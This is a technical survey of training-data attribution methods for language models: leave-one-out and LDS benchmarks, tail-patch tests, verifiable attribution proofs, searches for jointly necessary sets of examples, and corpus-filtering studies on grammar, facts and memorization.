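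Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't show that an example was necessary, because it ignores the size of the scores. Suppose the loss on a query is 0.002 nats below the threshold, and the true effects of 50 examples run from 0.00001 to 0.0005 nats. None of the examples is necessary. A method that multiplied every effect by 100 would rank them perfectly but wrongly predict that most are necessary. To test necessity, a method also needs a small error in nats, and Li and colleagues report only the ranking.

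### A thousand leave-one-out models

Because the LDS is noisy and measures the wrong kind of removal, an alternative benchmark could use single deletions. It would require training one model on the full data and a thousand more, each without one randomly chosen example. Every new attribution method would then be scored against the same thousand effects. Kreer and colleagues used the LDS because they considered thousands of leave-one-out runs prohibitive. Their comparison shows the drawback of the LDS. They repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment five times with new seeds, and on the larger datasets the gap between their covariance method and EK-FAC was within the margin of error.

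For a small model, a thousand runs are affordable. Speed-optimized code can train a model with 124 million parameters to the level of GPT-2 in about 2.33 minutes, using about 730 million tokens and eight H100 graphics processors. At that speed, 1,001 trainings take about 39 hours, which at $24 an hour is a one-time cost of about $930.

This would work well for methods like MAGIC that predict the fixed-run effect, as long as training is deterministic. Influence functions are harder to judge this way because their defenders say they predict an average over seeds. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* accordingly recommends averaging leave-one-out effects over the randomness of training. With the noise assumed in the earlier illustration, even perfect predictions of the averages would have a correlation of only 0.10 with single-pair results. The chance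 error of a correlation over a thousand examples is about 0.03, so the benchmark could tell a perfect method from a useless one but could hardly rank two decent methods. Averaging over 50 seeds would raise the correlation for perfect predictions to 0.58 and the cost to about $47,000.

The noise can be worse in other kinds of training. *RL-IF* (2026), which attributes the behaviour of simulated robots to reinforcement learning data, describes the signal-to-noise ratio of single deletions as extremely low. It therefore also uses an LDS based on 100 subsets of 4,096 samples.

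The results also depend on which thousand examples are deleted. Cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens, 730 million tokens make about 713,000 examples, so a random thousand is 0.14% of the data. Most of them will probably have effects too small to matter, and the sample will probably miss the few examples that the model needed for some query. Li and colleagues shrank the training set until each sequence had a larger effect, which makes the effects measurable but the model less realistic.

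The thousand-model benchmark looks worth building for fixed-run methods. For methods that predict averages, it would probably be better to use the same computation to test fewer examples with more seeds, as in the 2,550-run experiment.

### One further training step

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that retraining tests typically require hundreds or thousands of trainings, too many for tuning a method's settings. For large models even one retraining may be out of reach. The tail-patch test avoids retraining altogether:

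1. Take the $k$ training examples with the highest scores for a query.
2. Train the finished model on them for one more step.
3. Measure how much the probability of the query's target text rises.

Li and colleagues used this test on OLMo-3-7B and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, with $k$ set to 8 and 48. LoRIF's best settings raised the probability by 0.99% and 0.39%, compared with 0.55% and 0.18% for LoGRA. On GPT-2 small, where they had enough compute to run both tests, methods with a higher LDS mostly also had a higher tail-patch score. The exception was a method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

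That exception may reflect how the test works. A small step of plain gradient descent lowers the query's loss by about the gradient similarity times the learning rate, which is one term of TracIn's sum, so the test naturally suits methods built on gradients. But this can't fully explain the exception, because gradient similarity itself scored only 0.41% on OLMo-3-7B, below both LoGRA and LoRIF.

Tail-patch is also a poor guide to whether an example was necessary, because it adds the example to a model that has already trained on it. Another training step on A may well help the model, even though A′ makes A unnecessary. Conversely, if the model has memorized an example perfectly, the example's gradient is close to zero and another step on it changes almost nothing, even if the model could not have learned its content anywhere else.

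### Scoring by usefulness

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models, give two reasons for not scoring methods by leave-one-out tests or LDS. One is cost, since even an LDS takes hundreds of trainings. The other is that agreement with retraining doesn't show whether a method is useful for a particular job. They test three jobs instead:

- **Selecting training data.** The model trains on the selected data, and its benchmark results determine the method's score. To save computation, the pretraining version lasts only 200 steps.
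- **Finding toxic examples.** Fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 harmless ones.
- **Tracing facts.** The method has to find the training texts that support a fact, some of them paraphrased so that matching words are less of a giveaway.

No method was best at all three, and simple alternatives that don't use attribution, such as using a language model as a classifier, sometimes did as well or better. Attribution methods also got much worse at finding toxic examples when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style.

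The second reason is fair for someone who wants to clean a dataset, but it also means that success in these tests is weak evidence that the model needed a particular example. A method can find every toxic example in a dataset, and the model might have behaved the same way if any one of them had been left out of training.

### Changing one property of the data at a time

Keyword matching beats influence functions in some fact-tracing benchmarks and loses to them in others, including DATE-LM. Yu and colleagues argue that nobody can tell why, because the benchmarks differ in too many ways. Their October 2026 benchmark uses the invented facts described earlier and changes one property of the fine-tuning data at a time: the number of documents that teach each fact, the number of facts, or the presence of distractors. A distractor is a document worded like the query that doesn't contain the answer.

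If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top $N$. The table shows recall for the invented functions, with 50 facts.

| Method | One document per fact | 50 documents per fact | One document, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Redundancy and distractors both did serious damage, while the number of facts mattered less.

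Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way methods score a document. Only a few of its tokens teach the fact, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes their contribution. The usual loss makes this worse because each token's gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. A token that the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence therefore contributes very little, and the tokens that state the fact are often predicted this confidently.

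They computed the gradients from a different loss, the negative log-odds $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, which removes the factor $1 - p$ from the gradient, and they averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. The new loss alone raised it to 0.35, the top-ten rule alone to 0.30, and both together to 1.00. The gains were smaller on a second task, which taught invented rules for sorting objects. EK-FAC's average recall on that task rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while keyword matching found every document.

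Recall matches necessity only when a single document teaches the fact. Because the facts are invented, a model that never trained on that document could not have learned the answer elsewhere. In this setting, with both changes, EK-FAC and gradient similarity found the document every time.

Yu and colleagues also tested the new loss by retraining, using an existing fact-tracing dataset, FTRACE-TREX. They deleted the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest deletion, removing the documents TRAK chose lowered accuracy by 8% with the original loss and 40% with the new one. With both changes, the drop grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity. The documents ranked highest by the improved scores therefore mattered more to the model, at least as a group.

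### Checking somebody else's scores

Sometimes the person who needs the scores lacks the computing power to calculate them and must rely on someone who has a reason to cheat. A developer, for example, might pay data suppliers in proportion to the scores it reports. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents a protocol in which a prover with plenty of computing power supplies the scores and a verifier with limited computing power checks them.

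The verifier could train models on a few random subsets and see how well the scores predict the results. This measures the scores' mean squared error but doesn't show whether better scores exist. For example, the prover could compute honest scores, halve them all and save half the payments. The verifier might then measure an error of 0.22 without knowing that the honest scores have an error of 0.022.

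The protocol therefore compares the error of the supplied scores with the smallest error that any set of additive scores could achieve:

1. The verifier sends the prover a long list of random subsets and seeds, and secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The prover trains a model on each subset and returns all the models along with the scores.
3. The verifier repeats the marked trainings and stops if any model doesn't match.
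4. The verifier uses the returned models to estimate both the error of the scores and the smallest possible error. If the two differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the verifier rejects the scores.

Step 4 is possible because a method from 2022 can estimate the smallest possible error without finding the scores that achieve it. A prover who fakes many models will probably get caught in step 3, and Karchmer and colleagues prove that a few fakes can't distort the estimate much. An honest prover with near-optimal scores passes with high probability, while a dishonest prover has only a small chance of getting worse scores accepted, even with unlimited computing power.

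The verifier's work grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The prover's list grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.01 requires about 10,000 training runs by the verifier and a million by the prover, which is far too many for a large language model.

The guarantee also constrains any single example's score only loosely. The protocol codes an included example as +1 and an excluded one as −1, so a score of 0.05 means a difference of 0.10 in the output between including and excluding the example. If each example has an even chance of inclusion, adding 0.05 to one example's optimal score raises the mean squared error by only 0.05², or 0.0025. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept the altered score. Because the protocol tests predictions on random subsets, it would also approve scores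 that rank A and A′ above B when each example has an even chance of inclusion.

A claim that one particular example was necessary is much easier to check, because a verifier with the data, code and seed needs only two deterministic training runs, one with the example and one without.

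## Removing groups of examples when no single one is necessary

A model may not need any single training example to meet a threshold and still fail when several are missing. The problem is then to find the smallest set $S$ of examples such that

$$P\big(q; A(D, s)\big) \ \ge\ \tau\ >\ P\big(q; A(D \setminus S, s)\big)$$

Any set that satisfies this condition is jointly necessary. The model's performance depends on very little of its data if the smallest such set has three examples, whereas many examples support it if that set contains a third of the dataset.

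Suppose a model has to name the country where an invented composer was born, and four of its training documents are relevant:

| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The composer was born in Norland. |
| 2 | The composer was born in the town of Tavik. |
| 3 | Tavik is a port in Norland. |
| 4 | Norland's oldest theatre is in Tavik. |

Suppose also that the model can combine facts from different documents. It answers correctly if it trained on document 1, or on document 2 and at least one of documents 3 and 4. Deleting any one document leaves the answer correct, so all four leave-one-out effects are zero. But deleting documents 1 and 2 together makes the model fail, so adding up the effects would wrongly predict that deleting all four does no harm.

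Statisticians call this masking. Document 2 makes a difference only after document 1 is removed, so deleting one document at a time can't reveal document 2's effect. Unlike the copies A and A′, documents 1 and 2 aren't interchangeable, because document 2 is no use without document 3 or 4.

### Too many sets to check

Trying every set takes too long even for simple models. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking every set of 10 examples out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set, and every set of 11 about four and a half years. Retraining a language model takes far longer than a microsecond, and the datasets are much larger. For example, there are about $10^{471}$ ways to choose 128 blocks of text from 232,585.

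Researchers therefore usually score each example separately and add up the scores. An influence function's prediction for a group is already the sum of its predictions for the members.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested such sums on logistic regressions in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples, and retrained without each group. Some groups contained examples that shared a feature or a class, some were random, and others contained examples with especially high or low influence. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. Group size probably explains some of this correlation, since removing 25% of the data tends to have larger predicted and actual effects than removing 0.25%.

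When testing necessity, underestimating a group's effect is safer than overestimating it. If the sum of the influence estimates predicts that the model will fail without the group, actually removing the group will probably cause that failure, but a predicted pass is only weak evidence that the model would pass. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples showing that neither the high correlation nor the underestimation always holds.

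### Where adding up fails

For linear regression, the exact effect of deleting a group can differ greatly from the sum of the exact effects of its members. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that if an example has $c$ identical copies, each with leverage $h$, then deleting all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1 - h)}{1 - c h}$$

times the effect of deleting one. This is always more than $c$, and it grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. In the earlier three-point regression, the two copies of (1, 1) each had a leverage of 1/6, so the ratio is 2.5. Deleting one copy changes the parameter by 0.133, and deleting both changes it by 0.333.

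Hu and colleagues call this amplification. Deleting two examples together can also move a prediction less than deleting one of them, even when deleting each alone moves it in the same direction. They call this opposite effect cancellation.

The examples don't have to be copies for the sums to mislead. For a regression through the origin, Konrad and Kuschnig give the exact change in the slope when a set $S$ is deleted:

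$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i e_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}$$

Here $e_i$ is the residual of example $i$ in the fit to all the examples. Each deletion adds a term to the numerator and removes one from the denominator, so deleting an example with large inputs increases the effect of the other deletions.

This example has five points: P at (1, 5), Q at (2, 5), R at (−2, −5), and two more at (1, −1) and (1, −2). The least-squares line through the origin has a slope of 2. The goal is to bring the slope below 1 by deleting as few points as possible.

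| Deleted | New slope | Fall in the slope | Sum of the single falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.700 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Q or R | 1.714 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| P and Q | 1.167 | 0.833 | 0.586 |
| Q and R | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.571 |

Q and R are the smallest set that works. But P has the largest effect on its own, so a greedy search, which always takes the highest-scoring example, picks P and then Q. The slope is still 1.167 after removing those two, so the search has to remove R as well. It ends up with a set of three, even though removing P was unnecessary.

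In 2021, Kuschnig and colleagues proposed an adaptive search that refits the model and recalculates the scores after each deletion. Hu and colleagues found that it chose more influential sets than the one-pass version in tests on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They also proved that it avoids the cancellation problem when choosing two examples, provided that the most influential single example belongs to the best pair. Here the most influential single example, P, isn't in the best pair, so the adaptive search makes the same mistake and cannot put P back. It also requires retraining the model after every deletion, or several times per deletion if the experimenter averages over seeds.

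For a single regression coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig have since found an efficient method that always returns the best set of a given size $k$. It works by guessing the largest possible change, $\eta$, and improving the guess:

1. Start with $\eta = 0$.
2. Give each example the score $x_i e_i + \eta x_i^2$.
3. Take the $k$ examples with the highest scores and calculate the exact change from deleting them. This is the new $\eta$.
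4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen set stays the same.

In the five-point case with $k = 2$, the scores of P, Q and R start at 3, 2 and 2, so the method picks P and either Q or R, with a change of 0.833. With that value of $\eta$, the scores become 3.83, 5.33 and 5.33, so the method then picks Q and R, with a change of 1.333. It picks the same pair in the next round.

Repeating this for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ until the slope crosses the threshold gives the smallest removal set. If the regression has other variables, the method first removes their estimated effects and holds those estimates fixed. The method relies on the effect being a ratio of two sums, which is not true of a neural network.

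### Ranking, deleting and retraining

For neural networks, experimenters mostly use the one-pass greedy search, then retrain to check the result. Hu and colleagues trace its best-known form to Broderick, Giordano and Meager, who studied in 2020 whether dropping a little data could overturn a statistical study's conclusion. Their algorithm, ZAMinfluence, scores every data point with an influence function and selects the highest-scoring ones. In 2023, Yang and colleagues used similar searches to find training points whose removal would flip a single prediction.

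Applied to a language model, the procedure is:

1. Score every training example for the query.
2. Delete the $k$ examples with the highest scores and retrain with the same randomness.
3. Delete several random sets of $k$ examples and retrain without each.
4. If the model from step 2 still meets the threshold, try a larger $k$.

If the model from step 2 fails, the deleted set was jointly necessary for that run, even if the scores used to select it were poor. The smallest such set therefore has at most $k$ examples and may have far fewer.

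Deleting random sets as large as the top-ranked set shows whether its examples are unusually important or whether losing that much data would do similar damage anyway. If the model also fails after the random deletions, the top-ranked set is still jointly necessary, but so are many other sets.

If the model still passes, the experiment shows only that the removed set was not jointly necessary. In the composer case, the model still passes without documents 2, 3 and 4, but fails without documents 1 and 2. Showing that no set of a given size is jointly necessary requires an exhaustive search or a proof.

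Differential privacy can sometimes prove that no group of a given size is jointly necessary, since removing $k$ examples multiplies $\varepsilon$ by at most $k$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a negligible $\delta$ and an average score of 0.80, the average is guaranteed to be at least 0.756 without any two examples and at least 0.730 without any three. If the threshold is 0.75, no pair can be jointly necessary for the average score to reach it, but a set of three might be.

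### Shrinking a confirmed set

A set that makes the model fail may contain many examples that didn't matter. The experimenter can find them by putting members back:

1. Return one member to the training data and retrain.
2. If the model still fails, leave that member in the data. If the model passes, delete it again.
3. Do the same for every other member, and repeat the whole pass until nothing changes.

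When the procedure ends, returning any one of the group's remaining members to the training data restores the performance, so each is necessary for a model trained without the others. In the five-point regression, the procedure reduces the group found by the greedy search from P, Q and R to Q and R.

One pass would be enough if deleting more data could only make performance worse. Some examples are harmful, though, so a member that seemed unnecessary at first may matter once the set has changed.

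The result is not always the smallest set. Suppose an experimenter deletes all four composer documents, then tries returning them in numerical order. Returning document 1 makes the answer correct, so it stays out. Returning document 2 leaves the answer wrong, so it goes back into the data. Documents 3 and 4 then both stay out, because either would complete the chain with document 2. The final set of removed documents is 1, 3 and 4. Returning any one of them would make the answer correct, but removing only 1 and 2 would have been enough. Trying the documents in reverse order finds this smaller set.

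Each pass requires as many retrainings as the set has members. Returning half the set at once can greatly reduce that number. If the model still fails with 64 of 128 examples back in the data, one retraining has shown that none of those 64 needs to be removed to cause the failure. Every decision depends on a single run, so a claim about the training procedure still requires tests with new seeds.

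### Top-ranked removals in language models

Li and colleagues applied top-$k$ deletion to GPT-2 small and WikiText-103, with blocks of 512 tokens as the training examples. For each of 10 queries, they ranked all 232,585 blocks with LoRIF and with LoGRA, deleted the highest-ranked ones and retrained with three seeds. They did the same with the lowest-ranked blocks. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table gives the average change in perplexity from the model trained on all the data.

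| Blocks deleted | Highest-ranked, LoRIF | Highest-ranked, LoGRA | Lowest-ranked, LoRIF | Lowest-ranked, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

The first 128 blocks had a disproportionate effect. Deleting 18 times as many raised perplexity only about three times as much.

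The shorter training can't explain the increases in perplexity. Deleting 128 blocks removed only about 48 of 87,000 steps, and deleting the lowest-ranked blocks shortened training by the same amount but lowered perplexity.

The experiment did not include random deletions, so it doesn't show how much better the rankings were than chance. It also set no perplexity threshold for counting blocks as necessary. The deleted blocks were jointly necessary for a query under any threshold between its perplexity before and after the deletion, but the averages don't show whether a few blocks caused most of the increase. With only 10 queries, the averages are also imprecise.

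Heo and colleagues ran a similar test on WikiText-2, a smaller collection of Wikipedia text, and included random deletions. They ranked the training blocks by their total influence on 50 validation blocks, deleted between 50 and 300 of them, and fine-tuned GPT-2 again with five seeds. Deleting the blocks chosen by their compressed one-bit scores raised perplexity more than deleting those chosen by the other compression methods. They used the same ranking for every size, so each larger set contained all the smaller ones. As the five-point case shows, the best pair to delete may not include the best single example, so this design can miss the most damaging sets.

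### Delaying a skill without preventing it

The time of measurement matters for groups as well as for single examples. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, parts of a language model that raise the probability of "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. They used influence functions to score training sequences by their effect on these heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They considered only the stretch of training in which the heads form.

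They then retrained the models with the original data order and seeds but blocked the gradients from up to 10% of the sequences, chosen by influence. This kept the sequences in place but stopped the model from learning from them. The heads formed later or more weakly, while blocking the same number of random sequences made almost no difference. The most influential sequences were often highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and meaningless strings of repeated characters.

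But the models later reached similar induction scores with or without these sequences. The deleted group could be jointly necessary for reaching a given score partway through training, but it was not necessary for reaching that score by the end. Chen and colleagues describe the sequences as necessary for the heads' development, which is true only of its timing.

Many different sequences apparently had the same effect, since influential sequences from other stages of training could replace those from the stage under study. In Pythia 14M, induction heads still developed when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the sequences in the window. Preventing the heads altogether would probably require removing much of the training data.

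### Rewriting instead of deleting

Influence functions can also select examples whose deletion has little effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, cite two earlier studies, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025) and *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026), as evidence that deleting or upweighting influence-selected examples often has little more effect than doing the same to random examples.

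They wanted to know whether influence functions identified the wrong examples or whether deletion was a weak way to change a model. They fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion parameters on instructions paired with responses, and scored each pair by its influence on abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They took the most helpful or most harmful 2.5% of the data and deleted those examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. They kept the data in the same order in every run.

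Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and changing the weights by other amounts didn't help. Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The models abstained more often when the new responses declined to answer, and less often when the new responses gave an answer. Rewriting random examples had a smaller effect.

Luo and colleagues also tested safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows its scores on five safety benchmarks, where higher is better. "Helpful" examples are those the influence function scored as most helpful for refusing. The rewritten responses discouraged refusal.

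| Change to the training data | WJB-Harmful | DAN | TrustLLM | WildGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.693 | 0.763 | 0.937 | 0.841 |
| Delete helpful examples | 0.784 | 0.667 | 0.738 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| Delete random examples | 0.763 | 0.643 | 0.728 | 0.921 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite helpful examples | 0.334 | 0.567 | 0.445 | 0.514 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite random examples | 0.346 | 0.520 | 0.573 | 0.677 | 0.631 |

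On all five benchmarks, deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting the examples that the influence ranking rated helpful. With a HarmBench threshold of 0.80, neither deleted set was jointly necessary. The ranking was more useful for choosing examples to rewrite. It improved results on TrustLLM, WildGuard and HarmBench, but it made almost no difference on WJB-Harmful and did worse than random selection on DAN.

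Rewriting an example removes the old response and also trains the model on a new one that teaches the opposite, so a large effect from rewriting doesn't show that the model needed the original examples. Deleting the helpful examples lowered the HarmBench score by 0.016, while rewriting them lowered it by 0.425. If the two parts of the change add up, the new responses account for about 0.41 of that drop. The model probably didn't need the original examples because it had learned to refuse from the rest of the fine-tuning data or from pretraining.

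## What filtered training corpora show about facts, grammar and skills

Experimenters can choose which training examples to delete by a property of the text, such as containing the word "anymore", instead of by an influence ranking. They delete every example with that property, retrain the model, and check whether it still acquires the related ability. This tests whether the model needed that kind of data, not whether it needed any one example.

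If a model trained on the filtered corpus fails the test, the removed examples were jointly necessary. But there may be hundreds of thousands of them, and the model might have passed with just one of them removed. If the model still passes, the rest of the corpus was enough to teach the ability. In that case, probably no single removed example was necessary either. This isn't certain, because filtering also removes any harmful examples in the set, and one of the other removed examples might have been needed to counteract them.

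What a model's failure means depends on how broadly its training data was filtered. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), a study of the English phrase "let alone", used several versions of the training data. One lacked "let alone" and similar phrases such as "much less", while others lacked every sentence containing "let", "alone" or both. A model that has never read the word "alone" may fail a test on "let alone" simply because it doesn't know the word.

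### Grammar and facts after filtering

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, with each sentence as a training example. For each of four points of grammar, they deleted the sentences that displayed it and trained another model on the rest.

One of the four was the use of negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" and "ever" that normally need a negation or a question. The test used pairs such as "I'm not playing anymore" and the ungrammatical "I'm playing anymore". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results with 5.6 billion tokens.

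| Point of grammar | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% |

Accuracy on negative polarity items fell by 32 points, almost to chance, though this test had only 100 pairs. The filter deleted every sentence containing the tested words, so the filtered model had no training examples of them.

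The result also depends on how sentences are scored. Longer sentences tend to have lower total probabilities, and the grammatical sentence in these pairs is often longer because of the extra "not". When the researchers instead averaged the log-probability over tokens, filtering lowered accuracy only from 99% to 91%. They regard the filtered model's success as spurious because the extra word favours the grammatical sentence under this score. With an accuracy threshold of 80%, the deleted sentences count as necessary under total probability but not under the per-token average.

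The small drop for quantifiers after "there" may be due to the filter missing some sentences. In a sample of 100 sentences that the researchers labelled by hand, it caught only 78% of those it should have removed. The filter for questions caught 62%.

Each result also comes from a single seed. Each full model and its filtered counterpart started from the same parameters but trained on independently shuffled data. For reflexives, filtering changed accuracy by +4, −3, −44 and −25 points as the training data grew from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. This erratic pattern suggests that the exact size of any one drop is unreliable.

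Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts with statements linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They kept only facts whose entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. This left 601 facts in the openly licensed corpus and 3,221 in English Wikipedia. They trained a separate model on Wikipedia. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three differently worded statements.

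They took the facts that each full model had learned and deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 or more sentences. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on the openly licensed corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia.

| Facts | Openly licensed corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
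| Learned by both models | 61 | 398 |
| Learned only with the full data | 52 | 261 |
| Learned only with the filtered data | 30 | 158 |
| Learned by neither | 458 | 2,404 |

The drops of three to four points understate the losses, because the filtered models also got some new facts right. They missed 46% and 40% of the facts that the full models got right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, a model trained on few mentions of Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

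Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain some of the gains. If so, it probably explains some of the losses too, which would mean that the numbers of facts that depended on the deleted text are lower than 52 and 261. Retraining the model on the full corpus in a different order would show how many answers change by chance.

### What the influence methods retrieved

Sindlinger and colleagues then checked whether influence methods would have found the deleted sentences. They used only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each query, they ranked about five million training sentences by their influence on the correct statement minus their influence on an incorrect one. The table shows the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that showed the point of grammar.

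| Method | Quantifiers | Polarity items | Questions | Reflexives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 76.7 | 34.5 | 37.1 | 11.9 |
| TrackStar | 77.8 | 45.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 |
| K-FAC | 85.5 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 30.3 |

TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients of the training examples and queries. It did best on facts, but at most 35% of its top ten examples for the openly licensed corpus, and 26% for Wikipedia, mentioned both entities in the fact. Keyword matching with BM25 found sentences with reflexives every time, because the test pairs differed only in the reflexive word.

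Most of the other highly ranked sentences for grammar shared something with the query. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." All gradients were scaled to the same length, which gives a name more weight in a very short text. Other sentences contained only the wording of the relation, such as "capital of", sometimes with a different country.

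The influence methods didn't necessarily fail when they rated sentences without the filtered property as influential. Filtering showed that the deleted sentences mattered as a group, but not that the remaining ones were irrelevant. To test whether the remaining ones mattered, researchers would have to delete those rated influential.

### Indirect evidence for grammar

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran this test on 15 points of grammar from the BLiMP benchmark. In 2024, Patil and colleagues had deleted the sentences that displayed each of these points, one point at a time, and accuracy generally fell only modestly. The models must have learned from other sentences, but the 2024 experiment didn't identify which ones.

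Dai and colleagues trained five models of 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They ranked the sentences by influence, as estimated with EK-FAC, set aside those that matched the filter for the point of grammar, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then deleted those 60,000 and retrained with the same starting parameters and data order. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies.

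Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting the random ones for all 15 points of grammar in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the influential sentences for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points, while deleting those for a different point of grammar lowered it by 0.3.

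Some of the influential sentences were similar in structure to the test sentences. For example, one test of reflexives uses sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb, such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One of the most influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause.

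Accuracy fell even though the direct evidence was still in the training data, so that evidence alone wasn't enough to maintain the full model's performance. For the five points of grammar with enough direct evidence, Dai and colleagues also deleted 60,000 of the direct sentences at random, which reduced accuracy less than deleting the indirect ones. This doesn't show that a direct sentence matters less than an indirect one, because they chose the indirect sentences, but not the direct ones, for their influence.

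The largest drops generally came where the models trained on the full corpus were already weak. Those models scored only 55% on one of these points of grammar and 31% on another, so these drops can't be the loss of a skill the models had learned well. The researchers also didn't check by hand how much direct evidence had slipped past the filters. If some had, part of the effect would come from sentences they meant to exclude.

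### Text that survives its own deletion

In the verbatim-completion experiments of Liu and colleagues, models retrained without any exact copies of the passages could still finish many of them. The researchers also tried stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token window that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the passages. The table shows the results for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, which originally completed 151,598 passages.

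| Shared run that triggers deletion | Training tokens kept | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Tightening the filter from 50 tokens to 20 removed little more than half a percent of the data but eliminated four fifths of the remaining completions. Most of those completions therefore depended on texts that shared long stretches with the deleted passage. The exact filter had missed a copy of part of the US Constitution that had "where in" instead of "wherein", and copies of an advertisement selling essays that had a different essay title.

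Models can also learn to reproduce a text from shorter fragments. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on up to 2,000 altered copies of a text of about 250 tokens, replacing tokens at regular intervals with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the original when every other token in each copy was random, because different copies preserved different tokens. Fine-tuning on separate 25-token chunks surrounded by random tokens mostly failed. The copies were made for the experiment, so it doesn't show how often ordinary data have the same effect.

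The passages the model could still complete after the strictest filter were mostly predictable, such as a ten times table or the letters of the alphabet. A model can continue such a pattern without having read that particular instance. As the filters became stricter, an older public model and a model trained on separate data could complete a growing share of the remaining passages, which also suggests generalization from patterns. However, the strictest filter removed nearly a third of the data, so the smaller training set may account for some of the last drop in completions.

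### Facts spread across sentences and languages

A fact can also survive filtering because its parts appear in different sentences. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. To test whether it could answer in Persian using facts learned in English, they tried to delete 500 facts from the Persian data.

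Each fact had a subject and an object, such as Albert Einstein and Princeton, where he died. The test offered five answers, and the wrong ones were chosen to be plausible.

| Training data | Persian text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| English only | – | 26.0% |
| English and all the Persian text | 0 | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
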